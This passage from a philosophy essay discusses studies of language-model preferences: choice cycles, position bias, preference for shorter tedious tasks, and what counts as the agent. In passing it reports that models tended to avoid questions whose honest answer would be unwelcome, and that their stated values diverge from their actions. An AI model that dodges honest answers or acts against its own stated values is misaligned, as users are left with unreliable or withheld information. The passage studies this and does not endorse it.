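Studies of preferences are more relevant to reasons, because Shea's coherence requirement concerns what an agent pursues. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, such as requests to explain a concept or give relationship advice. In another, it made 720 choices between pieces of work from nine sectors of the economy.

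Wang and colleagues measured coherence by calculating how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle, like the votes of the forager's modules. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 for choices between questions. But several models were strongly biased towards the option in a particular position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. Excluding those models also weakened the correlation for pieces of work to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

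Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if we only want to measure coherence. But a model that picks whatever comes first is hardly choosing between the tasks, so doing this less often does not show that models have become better at balancing their goals. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe a useful check. If a model sees the same option under two labels, it should choose each label half the time. They treat this as one of several conditions for inferring stable preferences from a model's choices, none of which its architecture guarantees.

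Some choices seem to depend on what the tasks are like. Wang and colleagues offered models a short version of a task and a long one with twice as many items. Most models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

The tedium of a task may therefore be an explanatory reason for a model's choice, but it is less clear whether tedium is the model's own reason. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose. The experiments on rats suggest a further test. Researchers could tell a model that someone urgently needs the longer list, and see whether this outweighs the tedium. If it did, and the effect disappeared when the list was no longer needed, we would have better evidence that the model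 was weighing considerations and not just reacting to a type of task.

There is also evidence that models' choices vary with context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It concludes that these results do not show that a model has a stable utility function, meaning a fixed set of values for its options. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found a substantial gap between the values that language models state and what they do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences often diverge from their behaviour too. A gap of this kind in a model matters especially for views like Marchettoni's, because a system that regularly ignores the reasons it gives does not play Brandom's game well.

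Other inconsistencies are relevant only to how well a system performs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines six models that made judgements about flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a user. Their answers to different types of question did not fit any single set of values, but those values were supposed to be the user's. The inconsistency may therefore come from mistakes about the user, just as an estate agent can misjudge what a client would pay for a balcony without having conflicting desires.

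Before we call a language model incoherent, we also need to decide what to treat as the agent. The same model could produce both Abby's words and Bob's, and a disagreement between them would not make either of them incoherent. Likewise, a model that chooses cautiously in one conversation and recklessly in another might be supporting two agents, especially if its instructions gave it two different characters.

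It would be different if one assistant kept the same goal and memory through a long project, but in the afternoon undid its morning's work although nothing relevant had changed. That assistant would be like the forager whose shelter module throws out the seeds its food module brought in. Wang and colleagues mostly tested separate choices between two options, so their results are better evidence about a model's dispositions than about whether such an assistant would have unity of purpose.
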